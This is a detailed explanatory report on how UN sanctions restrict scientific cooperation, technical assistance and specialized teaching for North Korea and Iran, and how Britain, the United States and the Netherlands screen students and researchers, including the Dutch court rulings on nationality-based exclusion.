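The one approval is puzzling. According to the UN Security Council, a member state asked to issue work permits to North Koreans for medical training, and the committee approved the request under both paragraph 17 of resolution 2375, on workers, and paragraph 11 of resolution 2321. The work permits needed approval, but the training apparently did not, because the suspension excludes medical exchanges and medicine is not one of the fields that require the committee's approval. The state may have doubted whether one-way training counts as an "exchange", or it may have cited every provision that could apply.

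Exemptions for humanitarian relief are much better documented. NK News, a news site on North Korea, reported that the committee approved 38 of them in 2019. In a briefing published by the UN Security Council (2023), the committee put the total since 2018 at 99 and described the mechanism as one of its main areas of work. Aid agencies apply repeatedly, and in 2018 the committee adopted guidelines on how to do so. If scientists have used paragraph 11 at all, they have done so on a much smaller scale or out of public view.

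States' own reports do not fill the gap. The committee had received 102 reports on the implementation of resolution 2321 by the end of 2018 and 107 by the end of 2021, while the UN has 193 members. In 2016 the committee reassured UN agencies that asked whether their work in North Korea was allowed, but in 2018 it replied to only some of their requests, with a reminder of their obligations.

### The Yugoslav precedent

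The Council almost certainly took the core of paragraph 11 from paragraph 8 of resolution 757 (1992), adopted during the war in Bosnia. That paragraph required states to suspend "scientific and technical cooperation and cultural exchanges and visits" involving people or groups officially sponsored by or representing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

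The Council suspended scientific cooperation with Yugoslavia to isolate Belgrade. In the same paragraph, it told states to reduce the staff of Yugoslav diplomatic missions and to keep Yugoslavia's representatives out of sporting events. The clause on science had no connection with weapons and no exception for medicine or harmless fields. By adding exemptions in 2016, the Council turned a means of general isolation into something closer to a weapons control, though paragraph 11 still begins by halting cooperation in every field, a remnant of the older clause.

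The clause on sport helps somewhat to interpret the word "representing". At the Barcelona Olympics that summer, Yugoslav athletes competed as individuals under the Olympic flag, but Yugoslavia could not enter a team. By analogy, a North Korean who joins a project in a personal capacity would not be representing his country. But he might still be officially sponsored, a condition the Council left out of the sports clause.

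The effect of the 1992 clause on scientists is hard to isolate. The Council cut off most trade and air traffic in the same resolution, and hyperinflation in 1993 destroyed the value of salaries and research budgets. A Belgrade laboratory that lost foreign partners, journals and younger staff in those years could have lost them for any of these reasons.

In 1994 the Council eased the sanctions on sport and culture after Belgrade closed its border with the Bosnian Serbs to everything except humanitarian supplies. It suspended the wider sanctions in November 1995, the day after the parties initialed the Dayton peace agreement, and ended them in October 1996. It did so because of the peace settlement, not because it had decided that cutting off scientists was unfair or useless. The sanctions on North Korea also have no expiry date, so paragraph 11 will probably stay in force until the Council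 is satisfied about North Korea's weapons.

### The objection from science diplomacy

Supporters of joint research argue that it can protect lives and keep people in contact when their governments barely speak. An eruption of Mount Paektu would endanger people on both sides of the border, regardless of North Korea's missile program. Park made a similar point to NPR about disease. Researchers who study infections have to grow bacteria, which is also useful for making biological weapons, and he asked whether anyone would tell North Koreans and Chinese that they cannot study the diseases that kill their people.

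The exemptions, as worded, address much of this. Medical exchanges were never suspended, and even a disease study that did not qualify as one could pass the test, since growing bacteria does not help build a reactor or a missile. For the volcano research, the scientists need a finding from their own government and written notice to the UN sanctions committee. The Council also had a reason to suspend cooperation by default. Elizabeth Rosenberg, a former US Treasury official who helped oversee the sanctions on North Korea, told NPR that weapons need constant maintenance and upgrading, so training the next generation of scientists matters even though the country already has nuclear weapons.

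The objection is stronger in practice. An exemption that depends on a state's finding is useful only if an office in that state is willing to make the finding. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, warned on the day of the vote that some governments might have difficulty translating the sanctions into national rules. A volcanologist in a country with no such office has nobody to ask, and a cautious university will probably tell her to drop the project. Officials also have little to gain from approving such a project and may be blamed if it goes badly.

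The burden also seems to fall unevenly. Hammond said his team goes through many checks to comply with the sanctions, but NPR could not establish whether Chinese researchers face the same scrutiny. Joshua Pollack, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, and the independent researcher Scott LaFoy examined 1,304 papers by North Korean scientists and found that 913 were collaborations with Chinese colleagues. They thought about half of the 1,304 papers could have direct or indirect military uses, and that about 100 needed a close look. For any of the Chinese collaborations that continued after November 2016, other than medical exchanges, Beijing should have sought the committee's approval or notified it. The committee's reports for 2018 and 2021 mention no such requests or notifications.

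## Bans on technology and technical assistance tied to control lists

The Council first restricted knowledge by tying it to listed goods. In paragraph 8 of resolution 1718, adopted in October 2006, it banned supplying North Korea with equipment on certain control lists, the technology for it, or training in how to make or use it. Two months later it did much the same for Iran in paragraphs 3, 4 and 6 of resolution 1737. An official applying these paragraphs checks whether the knowledge on offer relates to a particular machine, material or computer program on a list, and does not have to judge whether a whole discipline is dangerous.

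Most embargoes cover only conventional arms and military goods and services, according to *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2016* from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. Those on Iran and North Korea also cover some goods, software and technologies with civilian uses.

### Two bans in each resolution

The original lists date from 13 October 2006, the day before the Council adopted resolution 1718. The United Nations' *Letter dated 13 October 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France* (2006) transmitted the nuclear list, S/2006/814. One part of the list covers nuclear equipment, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. According to the United Nations' *2006 List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006), the missile list, S/2006/815, is the annex of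 the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states.

Each resolution requires states to stop the supply, sale or transfer of listed technology, as with any other listed item, and also bans assistance connected with listed items. For North Korea, the assistance ban covers technical training, advice, services or assistance related to the items' provision, manufacture, maintenance or use. States must also prevent such help from coming from North Korea, so a foreign government may not hire North Korean missile engineers as advisers.

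Paragraph 6 of resolution 1737 sets out the ban for Iran. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *United Nations Sanctions (Iran) (Amendment) Regulation 2011* (2011) reproduces the resolution along with the later ones. The paragraph covers "any technical assistance or training" related to the supply, sale, transfer, manufacture or use of the prohibited items. It applies only to those items, so it did not bar training on equipment that Iran could still lawfully buy. The Security Council had exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr, so Russia could train the plant's staff to run the equipment it delivered.

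The Iran committee could also grant advance exemptions for technology or assistance that would "clearly not contribute" to sensitive nuclear work or delivery systems. The contract had to include end-user guarantees, and Iran had to promise not to use the technology or assistance for those purposes.

### The missile ban that needs no list

In paragraph 9 of resolution 1929 (2010), the Council barred Iran from any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches that use ballistic missile technology. It also required states to prevent the transfer to Iran of "technology or technical assistance" related to such activities.

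This ban is defined by an activity rather than a list of items. Advice on where to place tracking cameras around a launch pad might involve nothing on the missile list, but it would still relate to a launch. The separate UN Panel of Experts for Iran (2014) treated the country's missile test launches as violations of paragraph 9. If someone from another state had helped with those launches, that state would therefore have been in breach if it had failed to take the necessary measures to prevent the help.

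The Council did not define "capable", and it provided no exemption. The committee can approve harmless assistance otherwise banned by paragraphs 3, 4 and 6 of resolution 1737, but the Council did not extend this power to the new ban. Hong Kong's government put paragraph 9 into law in March 2011, nine months after receiving its instruction from Beijing, by prohibiting the transfer of any technology or assistance related to such missile activities. Companies there had to work out for themselves what counted as related. The dispute over the Iranian measures includes whether the 2025 snapback brought paragraph 9 back into force.

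### What the lists mean by technology

The lists the Council adopted define "technology", though these resolutions do not. The table paraphrases the definitions in the dual-use half of the nuclear list, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006). The other half, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006), contains the same definitions, except for software.

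| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Technology | Specific information required for the development, production or use of a listed item; it may take the form of technical data or technical assistance |
| Technical data | Blueprints, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, engineering designs and specifications, and written or recorded manuals and instructions |
| Technical assistance | Instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services; it may involve the transfer of technical data |
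| Software | One or more programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" |
| Development | All phases before production, such as design, design research, prototypes and pilot production schemes |
| Production | All production phases, such as manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing |

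On the control lists, technology means information in any form. A program is classed as software and has its own entries, while its manual is technical data. This distinction is easy to make for a machine controller but harder for the weights of an AI model.

The words "specific" and "required" narrow the definition considerably. A procedure for straightening centrifuge rotors on a listed machine is clearly specific to a listed item, but a lecture on metal fatigue is not, even though it may help someone who later designs a centrifuge.

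The definition of "use" is open to dispute because it joins its elements with "and". A supplier could claim that instructions for operating a machine are not "use" technology unless they also cover installation, repair and every other listed element. The dual-use list suggests otherwise, because it provides that approval to export an item also authorizes the minimum technology for its "installation, operation, maintenance, and repair". That authorization would be unnecessary if information were controlled only when it also covered overhaul and refurbishing.

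Each ban covers some conduct that the other misses. The assistance bans do not mention development, so on a narrow reading they might not cover helping North Korean engineers design their own version of a listed machine. That help would still be a banned transfer of technology, since design is part of development.

The lists were written as guidelines for exporters, and they control technology as strictly as the item itself only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". A state probably cannot rely on that phrase against the Council. The Council decided that states must prevent the transfer of listed technology, and it is unlikely to have meant to exempt states that lack a suitable law.

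### Published information and basic research

Information "in the public domain" is one of two kinds that the technology controls do not cover. It is information that someone has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright is not such a restriction, so a journal article qualifies even if readers have to pay for it. A manual that a manufacturer gives to 5,000 customers under a duty of confidentiality does not qualify, because the test is whether people are free to pass the information on, not how many have it. An unpublished thesis chapter is not in the public domain merely because its author intends to publish it.

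"Basic scientific research" means experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena and observable facts, and not directed primarily toward a practical aim. If two laboratories measure how the same steel stretches under load, one to understand how its crystals slip and the other to choose a material for a rotor, only the first is doing basic research. Much university engineering resembles the second laboratory's work, so this exclusion helps physicists more than it helps mechanical engineers.

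Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, or if shops sell it from stock without restriction and users can install it without substantial further help from the supplier. There is no exclusion for software written for basic research.

These exclusions limit what counts as controlled technology, but the Council did not repeat them in its assistance bans. A consultant who trains North Korean technicians on a listed machine, using only a published handbook, may therefore provide banned training without transferring controlled technology. He could argue that the Council took the phrase "technical assistance" from the lists and must have accepted their limits too. That argument is fair for someone who only hands over the handbook, but weaker for someone who spends a week coaching trainees in skills that the handbook alone would not give them.

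### A control program and a week of training

Suppose a factory in North Korea orders a program from an Italian company that lets a controller move five axes of a milling machine at once. The order includes a week of training for two technicians. An official using the 2006 dual-use list would take these steps:

1. **Find the listed item.** A milling machine is listed if it positions its tool to better than 6 micrometers, has two or more contouring rotary axes, or can coordinate at least five axes at the same time. This one passes the last test, so its accuracy does not matter. Software that enables a controller to coordinate five or more axes has its own entry, whether it travels inside the controller or separately.
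2. **Ask what the information is required for.** The program needs no further link because it is itself listed. The training covers operation and maintenance, which are forms of use.
3. **Apply the exclusions.** The company installs the program on site and forbids copying, so it is neither ordinary retail software nor in the public domain. The training draws on the company's confidential manual and is not basic research.
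4. **Check the assistance ban separately.** The training would help North Korea use a listed machine and program, so Italy must prevent it even if the official has misjudged an exclusion.

Sending the program over the internet probably makes no difference, because it is fixed on the company's disk before the transfer and on the factory's disk afterwards.

If the same order had been for Iran, resolution 1737 would at first have required Italy to stop the dual-use machine only if Italy determined that it would contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work. In resolution 1803 (2008), the Council banned supplying Iran with any item on the dual-use list without requiring that judgment, with exceptions for light-water reactors and IAEA technical cooperation.

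The next table changes one fact at a time in the North Korean order. It shows only the result under the list-based bans. Several of these transfers would also face other obstacles, including the later ban on industrial machinery.

| Changed fact | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has three linear axes and is accurate to 10 micrometers | Outside the 2006 list | It fails all three tests |
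| The machine has four axes, one of them rotary, and is accurate to 10 micrometers | Outside the 2006 list; machine and training banned since March 2016 | The committee later added all four- and five-axis computer-controlled machine tools |
| Anyone may download the program and pass it on | Program excluded; training still banned | The assistance ban has no public-domain exclusion |
| The technicians are Chinese citizens employed by the factory | Still banned | The help goes to North Korea, whatever the trainees' nationality |
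| The company gives a general talk on why cutting tools vibrate | Probably allowed under the lists | The information is specific to no listed item |

The March 2016 entry comes from a shorter list of sensitive goods in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 April 2016 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2016). The committee used this list to cover goods just below the older thresholds. The 2006 list covered maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, starting at a tensile strength of 2,050 megapascals, and the new list starts at 1,500.

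The shorter list is also less complete. Its entry for frequency changers, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, includes specially designed software, but its entry for machine tools does not mention software. The list therefore covers a four-axis machine but does not clearly cover a program for it.

### Conventional arms and unlisted items

The nuclear and missile lists leave out many goods that would help an ordinary army. In paragraph 7 of resolution 2321, the UN Security Council extended the technology and assistance bans to a new list of dual-use items for conventional arms. It gave the committee 15 days to adopt the list and said it would do so itself if the committee failed. The committee adopted the list on the last day, 15 December 2016.

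Training on an item from this list is banned even if it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or missiles. The teaching ban does not cover teaching unrelated to those weapons, and under the cooperation suspension, a state deciding whether to allow a project has to consider only the project's contribution to nuclear and missile programs.

No list can include everything a weapons program might buy. The UN Panel of Experts (2015) for North Korea described cases of the country procuring foreign commercial items to develop its military systems. The Council responded to this kind of problem with catch-all clauses. Under paragraph 27 of resolution 2270, a state must block the transfer of any item that it determines could contribute to North Korea's prohibited programs. For Iran, the Council lowered the test for unlisted items from "would" contribute to "could" contribute in paragraph 13 of resolution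 1929.

The word "item" in paragraph 27 may not include knowledge. The Council often writes "items, materials, equipment, goods and technology", so a government could argue that it chose the shorter word deliberately. The broader reading is more convincing because the control lists include software and technology. One government adopted this reading in a report to the committee (United Nations, 2016), which applied its national ban to "technologies" as well as goods that could contribute to the programs. On this reading, the clause can fill the gap for the four-axis program.

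A weakness of a catch-all clause is that the ban depends on the state's determination. If no official examines a proposed transfer, the state makes no determination, and the exporter cannot learn from the control list that he should ask for one.

### How the three instruments compare

The list-based bans go out of date because the Council adopts particular revisions of the lists rather than whichever is current. In 2010 it replaced the nuclear part of the Iranian list with a version from November 2007 but kept the dual-use part at revision 7, which it had used since 2006 and which was superseded by revision 8 three weeks later.

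The North Korean lists show the same pattern. The UN Security Council's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export*, the committee's index, includes a missile list from 2014 and revision 10 of the dual-use nuclear list, from November 2016. According to an IAEA circular (2022), the exporting states had reached revision 12 by September 2022. A government may apply the newer revision under its own law, but its UN duty is still tied to the older one. The index has no conventional list later than October 2017, although the Security Council had repeated in August 2017 that the committee must update the list every 12 months. The committee may have reviewed the list and found nothing to add.

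Even a few years' delay can matter. In 2005, the exporting states added the five-axis test to their machine-tool entries, partly to catch machines that move entirely on linear axes. Under the earlier tests, such a machine could escape control if it was not accurate enough, because it had no rotary axes to count.

The teaching ban and the cooperation suspension do not depend on a list of equipment, so a new technique can count as advanced manufacturing as soon as someone invents it. But officials have to interpret terms that the Council did not define.

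| | List-based bans | Teaching ban | Cooperation suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Iran and North Korea | Iran (advisory) and North Korea | North Korea |
| What brings knowledge within the rule | A link to a listed item, or a state's finding under a catch-all clause | A subject linked to nuclear or missile work | A partner whom the state sponsors or who represents it |
| Does the recipient's nationality decide? | No | Yes | No |
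| Published information | Outside the technology ban, but not clearly outside the assistance ban | No exclusion | No exclusion for joint work based on it |
| Basic research | Outside the technology ban | No exclusion | Suspended unless an exemption applies |
| Main difficulty | Old lists and exact thresholds | "Specialized" and "advanced" | "Officially sponsored" and "cooperation" |

The teaching ban and the assistance ban often do not cover the same people. A North Korean who takes a master's degree in computational fluid dynamics may never receive information specific to a listed item, but the teaching ban still applies to her. The teaching ban does not cover a Chinese mechanic whom a North Korean factory sends abroad to learn to repair a listed vacuum pump, but the assistance ban prohibits his training.

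List-based bans are also easier for companies to follow than for universities. An exporter sells a defined product and can check its data sheet against the list before signing a contract. A doctoral supervisor often cannot predict which instruments a student will need in the third year, or whether a project that began as basic research will have a practical aim by then.

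## How governments screened students and researchers, and what courts said

A university can rarely tell from an application whether the applicant will work on a weapon, so governments have taken over much of the screening. Britain first considers the subject an applicant plans to study. The United States starts with citizenship and career plans, and the Netherlands also started with nationality until its courts ruled against this approach.

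### The European Union's two articles

In the European Union, ministers of the member states put UN sanctions into a common decision, which binds every member state and which each government then carries out. The Security Council had only called upon states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities and delivery systems. Article 21 of Decision 2010/413 made this a duty under EU law, providing that member states "shall, in accordance with their national legislation, take the necessary measures to prevent" such teaching.

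Because the EU text refers to national legislation, each government can choose its own method. The reference also makes it harder for a government to argue that the text requires it to set aside its own law on discrimination.

The matching article on North Korea, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces, names all eleven subjects that the Security Council listed in 2016, and its second paragraph suspends scientific cooperation. But the article keeps some older wording, covering disciplines that "would" contribute to nuclear activities "and" delivery systems, whereas the Security Council wrote "could" and "or" in resolution 2270. This matters little for the named subjects, which the article expressly includes. For an unnamed one, such as applied mathematics, an official who read only the European text might admit a North Korean whom the UN text excludes, which would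 breach the member state's UN duty.

Neither article creates an office, a form or a deadline. Each government had to invent those for itself.

### Britain: a certificate for a subject

Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, or ATAS, which dates from 2007. Foreigners need a certificate from it before they can study or do research in certain subjects. Under the current guidance, FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, an application goes roughly like this:

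1. The university looks up the official subject code of the course or project and tells the applicant whether it requires a certificate.
2. The applicant checks whether he is exempt. Nationals of 38 countries, mostly European states and close allies, need no certificate, and neither do people with permanent residence.
3. He applies online, free of charge. He lists his earlier studies, jobs, publications and funding, describes the modules or research plan, names his supervisor, and gives two referees whom he has ideally known for more than three years.
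4. Officials compare this with academic and official records. They treat anything they cannot confirm as false, and they refuse applications that contain false information.
5. They e-mail the result to the applicant and the university. He needs the certificate to apply for most student and work visas, and on other visas he needs it before he starts.

The certificate covers only one project. A doctoral student has to apply again if their supervisor changes or their course ends three months or more later than planned.

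Taught master's degrees, doctorates, research posts and undergraduate courses with a built-in master's year can all require a certificate. Ordinary bachelor's degrees do not. The Security Council made no such exception, so Britain would need some other way to stop a North Korean from taking a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering. The scheme is broader than the UN bans in another respect. According to *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*, it also protects advanced conventional military technology, whichever country might want it.

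ATAS is only partly "country-agnostic", as the government called it in an answer published by the UK Parliament (2023), because its exemptions depend entirely on nationality. Someone with two nationalities is exempt if one of them is on the exempt list and they hold a valid passport from that country with a British visa linked to it. An Iranian who is also Canadian can therefore avoid the check. So can a North Korean defector who travels on a South Korean passport, even though the UN teaching ban, on its more natural reading, still covers them.

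Applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme have roughly doubled, from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, gave these figures in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2026) and attributed the rise partly to the scheme's expansion. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), the FCDO received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and 670 of them, about 2 percent, took longer than the standard 30 working days. The true share is probably a little higher, because applications made in the last six weeks of that period could not yet be late.

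Refusals are harder to count. A member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants the government had approved and refused each year. Ministers declined to release figures for any single country on national security grounds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials refuse Iranians more often than applicants from other countries.

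Universities describe a slower system than ministers do. Wendy Chamberlain, whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, said in the January 2026 debate that some of the university's applicants had waited up to six months, and that about a tenth of its ATAS students had had their start dates affected. Her figures and the government's can both be right, because St Andrews makes no formal offer until the certificate arrives, and the student cannot apply for a visa without that offer. Even a decision within 30 working days can therefore come too late for someone who applied in August.

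Chamberlain also described a Syrian academic at St Andrews whose father died while officials were checking his renewal. If he had left for the funeral, he would have had to restart both his visa and ATAS applications. When her staff called the FCDO, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. According to Malhotra, the team finished the case about 14 days after learning of the circumstances, but by then the funeral was over.

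Malhotra said officials were working on faster sorting of applications, extra staff for complex cases and better software. Six days after the debate, her colleague Stephen Doughty said in reply to a separate question that the government saw no need for a new service standard (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2026).

### The United States: a visa test and a license test

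American officials can intervene when a student applies for a visa and when someone in the United States is about to show controlled technology to a foreigner.

Section 501 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 requires the Secretary of State to refuse a visa to an Iranian citizen if the Secretary determines that the person is coming for higher education to prepare for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science, nuclear engineering or a related field in Iran. Congress went further than the Security Council by including energy, since petroleum engineering does not contribute directly to a bomb. The section does not mention missiles, so officials would need another ground to refuse an Iranian rocket engineer, such as the general bar on people who come to evade export laws.

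In practice, a consular officer decides using the application form, an interview and security checks by agencies in Washington. These checks have no fixed deadline. The test is what the applicant plans to do afterward, so two Iranians with the same degree and a place on the same course can get different answers if the officer believes that one will return to the oil ministry and the other will teach in Toronto. American courts seldom review a consular refusal.

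The second rule covers deemed exports. Under the regulation that 38 North reproduces, "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Source code is the human-readable form of a program, and this definition excludes object code, the form that a machine runs. For example, if a laboratory in Ohio wants an Iranian postdoctoral researcher to use its confidential manual for a controlled vacuum furnace, it has to work out which control entry covers the manual and whether shipping the manual to Iran would require a license. If so, the laboratory needs a license to show it to him. It applies to the Commerce Department, which consults other departments and normally has to settle the application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days.

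The law goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Iranian who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian. American permanent residents and people with refugee protection do not count as foreign persons. The rule also exempts published information, teaching in university catalog courses, and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Most lectures and much laboratory work therefore need no license. The restriction mainly affects proprietary data and controlled equipment, from which a visiting researcher might learn the most.

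Universities manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out how they will keep restricted material from people who aren't allowed to see it. 38 North lists locks, encryption and limits on what staff may discuss among the measures. A university outside the United States may also need an American license if it lets a North Korean use American equipment or technology. The European Union's 2021 export regulation covers technical assistance to residents of third countries who are temporarily in the Union, so it depends on where people live rather than on their nationality. That clause may cover a French citizen who lives in Tehran and visits Lyon, but not an Iranian settled in Lyon.

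The United States has no single total to compare with Britain's, because embassies refuse some people visas, others never get a license, and universities turn away others on their own initiative. In June 2025 a presidential proclamation suspended the entry of Iranian nationals, including new students, with limited exceptions. While such a suspension lasts, section 501 changes the outcome of few visa applications.

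### An exclusion that the law did not require

In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced that it would stop admitting Iranian nationals to several graduate programs, including chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering, physics, chemistry, microbiology and polymer science. The university cited section 501. It apparently reasoned that it should not admit students who could not get visas to study these fields, or could not return after a trip home.

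The State Department said the law did not bar Iranians from studying science and engineering and that the department judged visa applications case by case. Students and faculty protested. On 18 February, less than two weeks after the announcement, the university said it would admit Iranians again and draw up individual study plans where the sanctions required them.

The university had made two mistakes. Section 501 instructs the officials who issue visas and control entry, not universities. It also applies only to students who plan a career in Iran, but the university excluded Iranians without asking about their plans. Microbiology was an especially odd choice, since it has little to do with nuclear work or oil. Lawyers call this over-compliance. It happens because a university that admits someone it should not have taught may face a federal investigation, while a rejected applicant in Iran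 usually can do little about it. Amherst's policy was unusual mainly because the university published it. A department that quietly stops making offers to Iranians has the same effect, but people cannot protest a policy they don't know about.

### The Dutch rule and three judgments

A Dutch order of June 2008 barred Iranian nationals from five nuclear locations, including the Urenco enrichment plant, the research reactor in Delft and the power station at Borssele, and from their databases. It also prohibited anyone from giving Iranians specialized training that could contribute to Iran's programs unless the education minister granted an exemption. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010), a later order in the Dutch official gazette, describes this first version and the litigation that followed.

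A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all of Iranian origin, joined a campaign group in suing the state. They argued that the rule was discriminatory, stigmatizing, and neither necessary nor effective. On 3 February 2010 the district court in The Hague agreed that it was discriminatory and declared the provisions non-binding.

The state appealed, arguing that its distinction was lawful, but it also softened the rule. In July 2010 it dropped the ban on the nuclear sites, conceding that the ban had too little to do with passing on knowledge. It wrote into the order that the minister would refuse an applicant only if he judged the risk of a contribution to Iran's programs unacceptably large, and it clarified that the student had to apply. An annex listed nine fields, such as the chemistry of rocket fuels, laser enrichment and vacuum technology. The government exempted bachelor's degrees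 because it thought they were not specialized enough. The explanatory note gave refugees and dual nationals as examples of applicants from whom Iran would not necessarily benefit. Zijlstra (2012), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, told parliament that the ministry had so far refused only three requests under the new version.

The court of appeal in The Hague rejected the state's appeal on 26 April 2011. berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof* reproduces the claimants' press release, which is partisan but fairly detailed. According to it, the court found that the Security Council had never called for excluding one population group, that the stigma had reduced the claimants' chances of academic posts and research places, and that the exclusion was ineffective. The court reportedly added that if the state wanted to protect its secrets better, it should take extra measures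 that applied to everyone.

The state took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it on 14 December 2012. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Iraanse studenten en gevoelige informatie*, a chronicle of Dutch nuclear affairs, the courts tested the rule against Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees equal protection of the law. Under Article 26, a government may distinguish by nationality if it has a legitimate aim and a reasonable and objective justification. Nobody doubted that keeping nuclear knowledge from Iran's weapons engineers was a legitimate aim, but the state had difficulty justifying a rule based on nationality, since most Iranians posed no such risk and some people of other nationalities might.

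The finding about the Security Council is consistent with paragraph 17 of resolution 1737, even though that paragraph refers to "Iranian nationals". The Council asked states to prevent teaching that would contribute to certain programs, and a government can do that by assessing each applicant. The paragraph is also only advisory. If it had been binding, the state could have argued that Article 103 of the UN Charter gave it priority over the Covenant. That argument is much stronger for a government defending a nationality-based rule for North Koreans, since resolution 2270 is binding and sets no test of individual risk, but no Dutch court had to decide that case.

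The government was slow to change the rule for anyone else. After the lower courts ruled, it told parliament in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the judgments bound it only toward the claimants. In February 2013 a newspaper reported that Iranians were still shut out of some courses despite the Supreme Court's ruling, and members of parliament asked why. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2013), education minister Jet Bussemaker replied that the article had left out the government's work on revising the rule.

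The revision took effect in November 2013. Under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2013), students and researchers of every nationality, including the Dutch, needed an exemption for the listed fields. To keep the burden small, the government cut the list to six entries, all at Delft University of Technology:

- the physics of nuclear reactors
- specialized knowledge of the Delft reactor hall
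- hypersonic aerodynamics
- guidance, navigation and control systems
- re-entry technology
- a student rocket project called Stratos

The courts had objected to the rules on who needed permission. The government responded by changing both those rules and the list of fields that required permission. In 2010, an Iranian needed an exemption to study vacuum technology for enrichment or missiles. In 2014, that field was no longer on the list, so she did not need an exemption to study it, although the general ban on passing on dangerous knowledge remained.

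### The Dutch system from 2019 to 2026

The EU suspended Article 21 under the 2015 nuclear agreement, but Dutch ministers remained concerned about Iran's missiles. In a March 2019 letter published by the Tweede Kamer, they cited a recent case, which they did not describe, and announced closer checks on students and researchers with possible links to the missile program. As a different legal basis, they used the EU's ban on technical assistance for listed missile technology. In August 2019 the European Commission gave a formal opinion that some higher education and applied research can amount to technical assistance. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 2 juni 2023* (2023), Dutch officials then screened people in two stages. A desk at the education ministry examined a questionnaire and supporting documents, and passed doubtful cases to a task force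 of education and foreign ministry officials.

The checks covered professors, technicians, doctoral candidates and other researchers in the listed fields, and master's students only once they began their thesis research. Officials left out earlier students because what they learn is available in open sources. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it relies on a public-domain exception that is in the control lists and not in the teaching ban. Officials told applicants to cover the photograph and citizen number on their passport copies, and used names and birthplaces only to look for a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. Everyone fills in the same form, but an applicant born in Shiraz with a brother at an Iranian university will still face more questions than one born in Utrecht.

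By July 2021 officials had screened more than 750 people from five universities and one college, and judged that about ten might pass on knowledge useful to Iran's missile program, deliberately or not (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2021). In those cases the task force warned the university, which had to decide how to respond. Its options ranged from shielding critical knowledge to ending the person's studies. Applicants who were denied an exemption under the separate North Korea rules could object to the ministry within six weeks. People whose university had received a warning about Iran could not, because the warning was legally only advice. They had to raise their objections with the university instead.

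For about ten people, the Iranian system therefore offered less protection than the one the courts had struck down. A university that ignores a government warning risks breaking EU law, so the warning is close to an order, but nobody has to defend it before a judge.

Later figures are similar. Eppo Bruins, then education minister, told parliament that fifteen applicants had not received clearance, according to *Fifteen rejections due to risk of leaking sensitive information* in Delta, the university newspaper in Delft. The ministry had refused two outright, and the other thirteen had prompted a warning. Delta also reported in *What do you know about the knowledge embargo?* that a decision could take up to thirteen weeks, long enough to delay a master's student's graduation.

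Snapback changed the legal basis again when the EU restored Article 21 on 29 September 2025. Five months later, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026) put it back into Dutch law. Applicants of all nationalities again need an exemption, which the minister must grant unless he considers the risk unacceptably large. Bachelor's and associate degrees are not covered, and people about whom the ministry had already advised a university do not have to apply again.

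The new list has fourteen entries, up from six in 2013. The first eleven are the subjects that the Security Council named for North Korea, with slight changes of wording, so the Dutch government has in effect applied the North Korean list to Iran. The Dutch rule also covers knowledge that "can" contribute to Iran's programs, whereas the EU article uses "would". Both choices make the rule broader than Article 21 strictly requires. But the return of the exemption helps applicants in one way, because a refusal is once more a formal decision that they can contest. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?*, officials now check each application against the sanctions on North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia's war in Ukraine together, and applicants have six weeks to object.

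The table uses the earlier example of an Iranian engineer who has designed hospital ventilation for five years and wants a master's degree in computational fluid dynamics. It does not cover the US entry suspension.

| | Britain | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the check | The course's subject code and his lack of an exempt nationality | The field: the 2026 list names fluid dynamics, and a Dutch classmate needs an exemption too | His citizenship and planned career |
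| Who decides | The FCDO | The education minister | A consular officer; the Commerce Department for controlled technology |
| Main evidence | Studies, jobs, publications, funding, referees | Questionnaire, documents, public sources, links with Iran | Application, interview, security checks |
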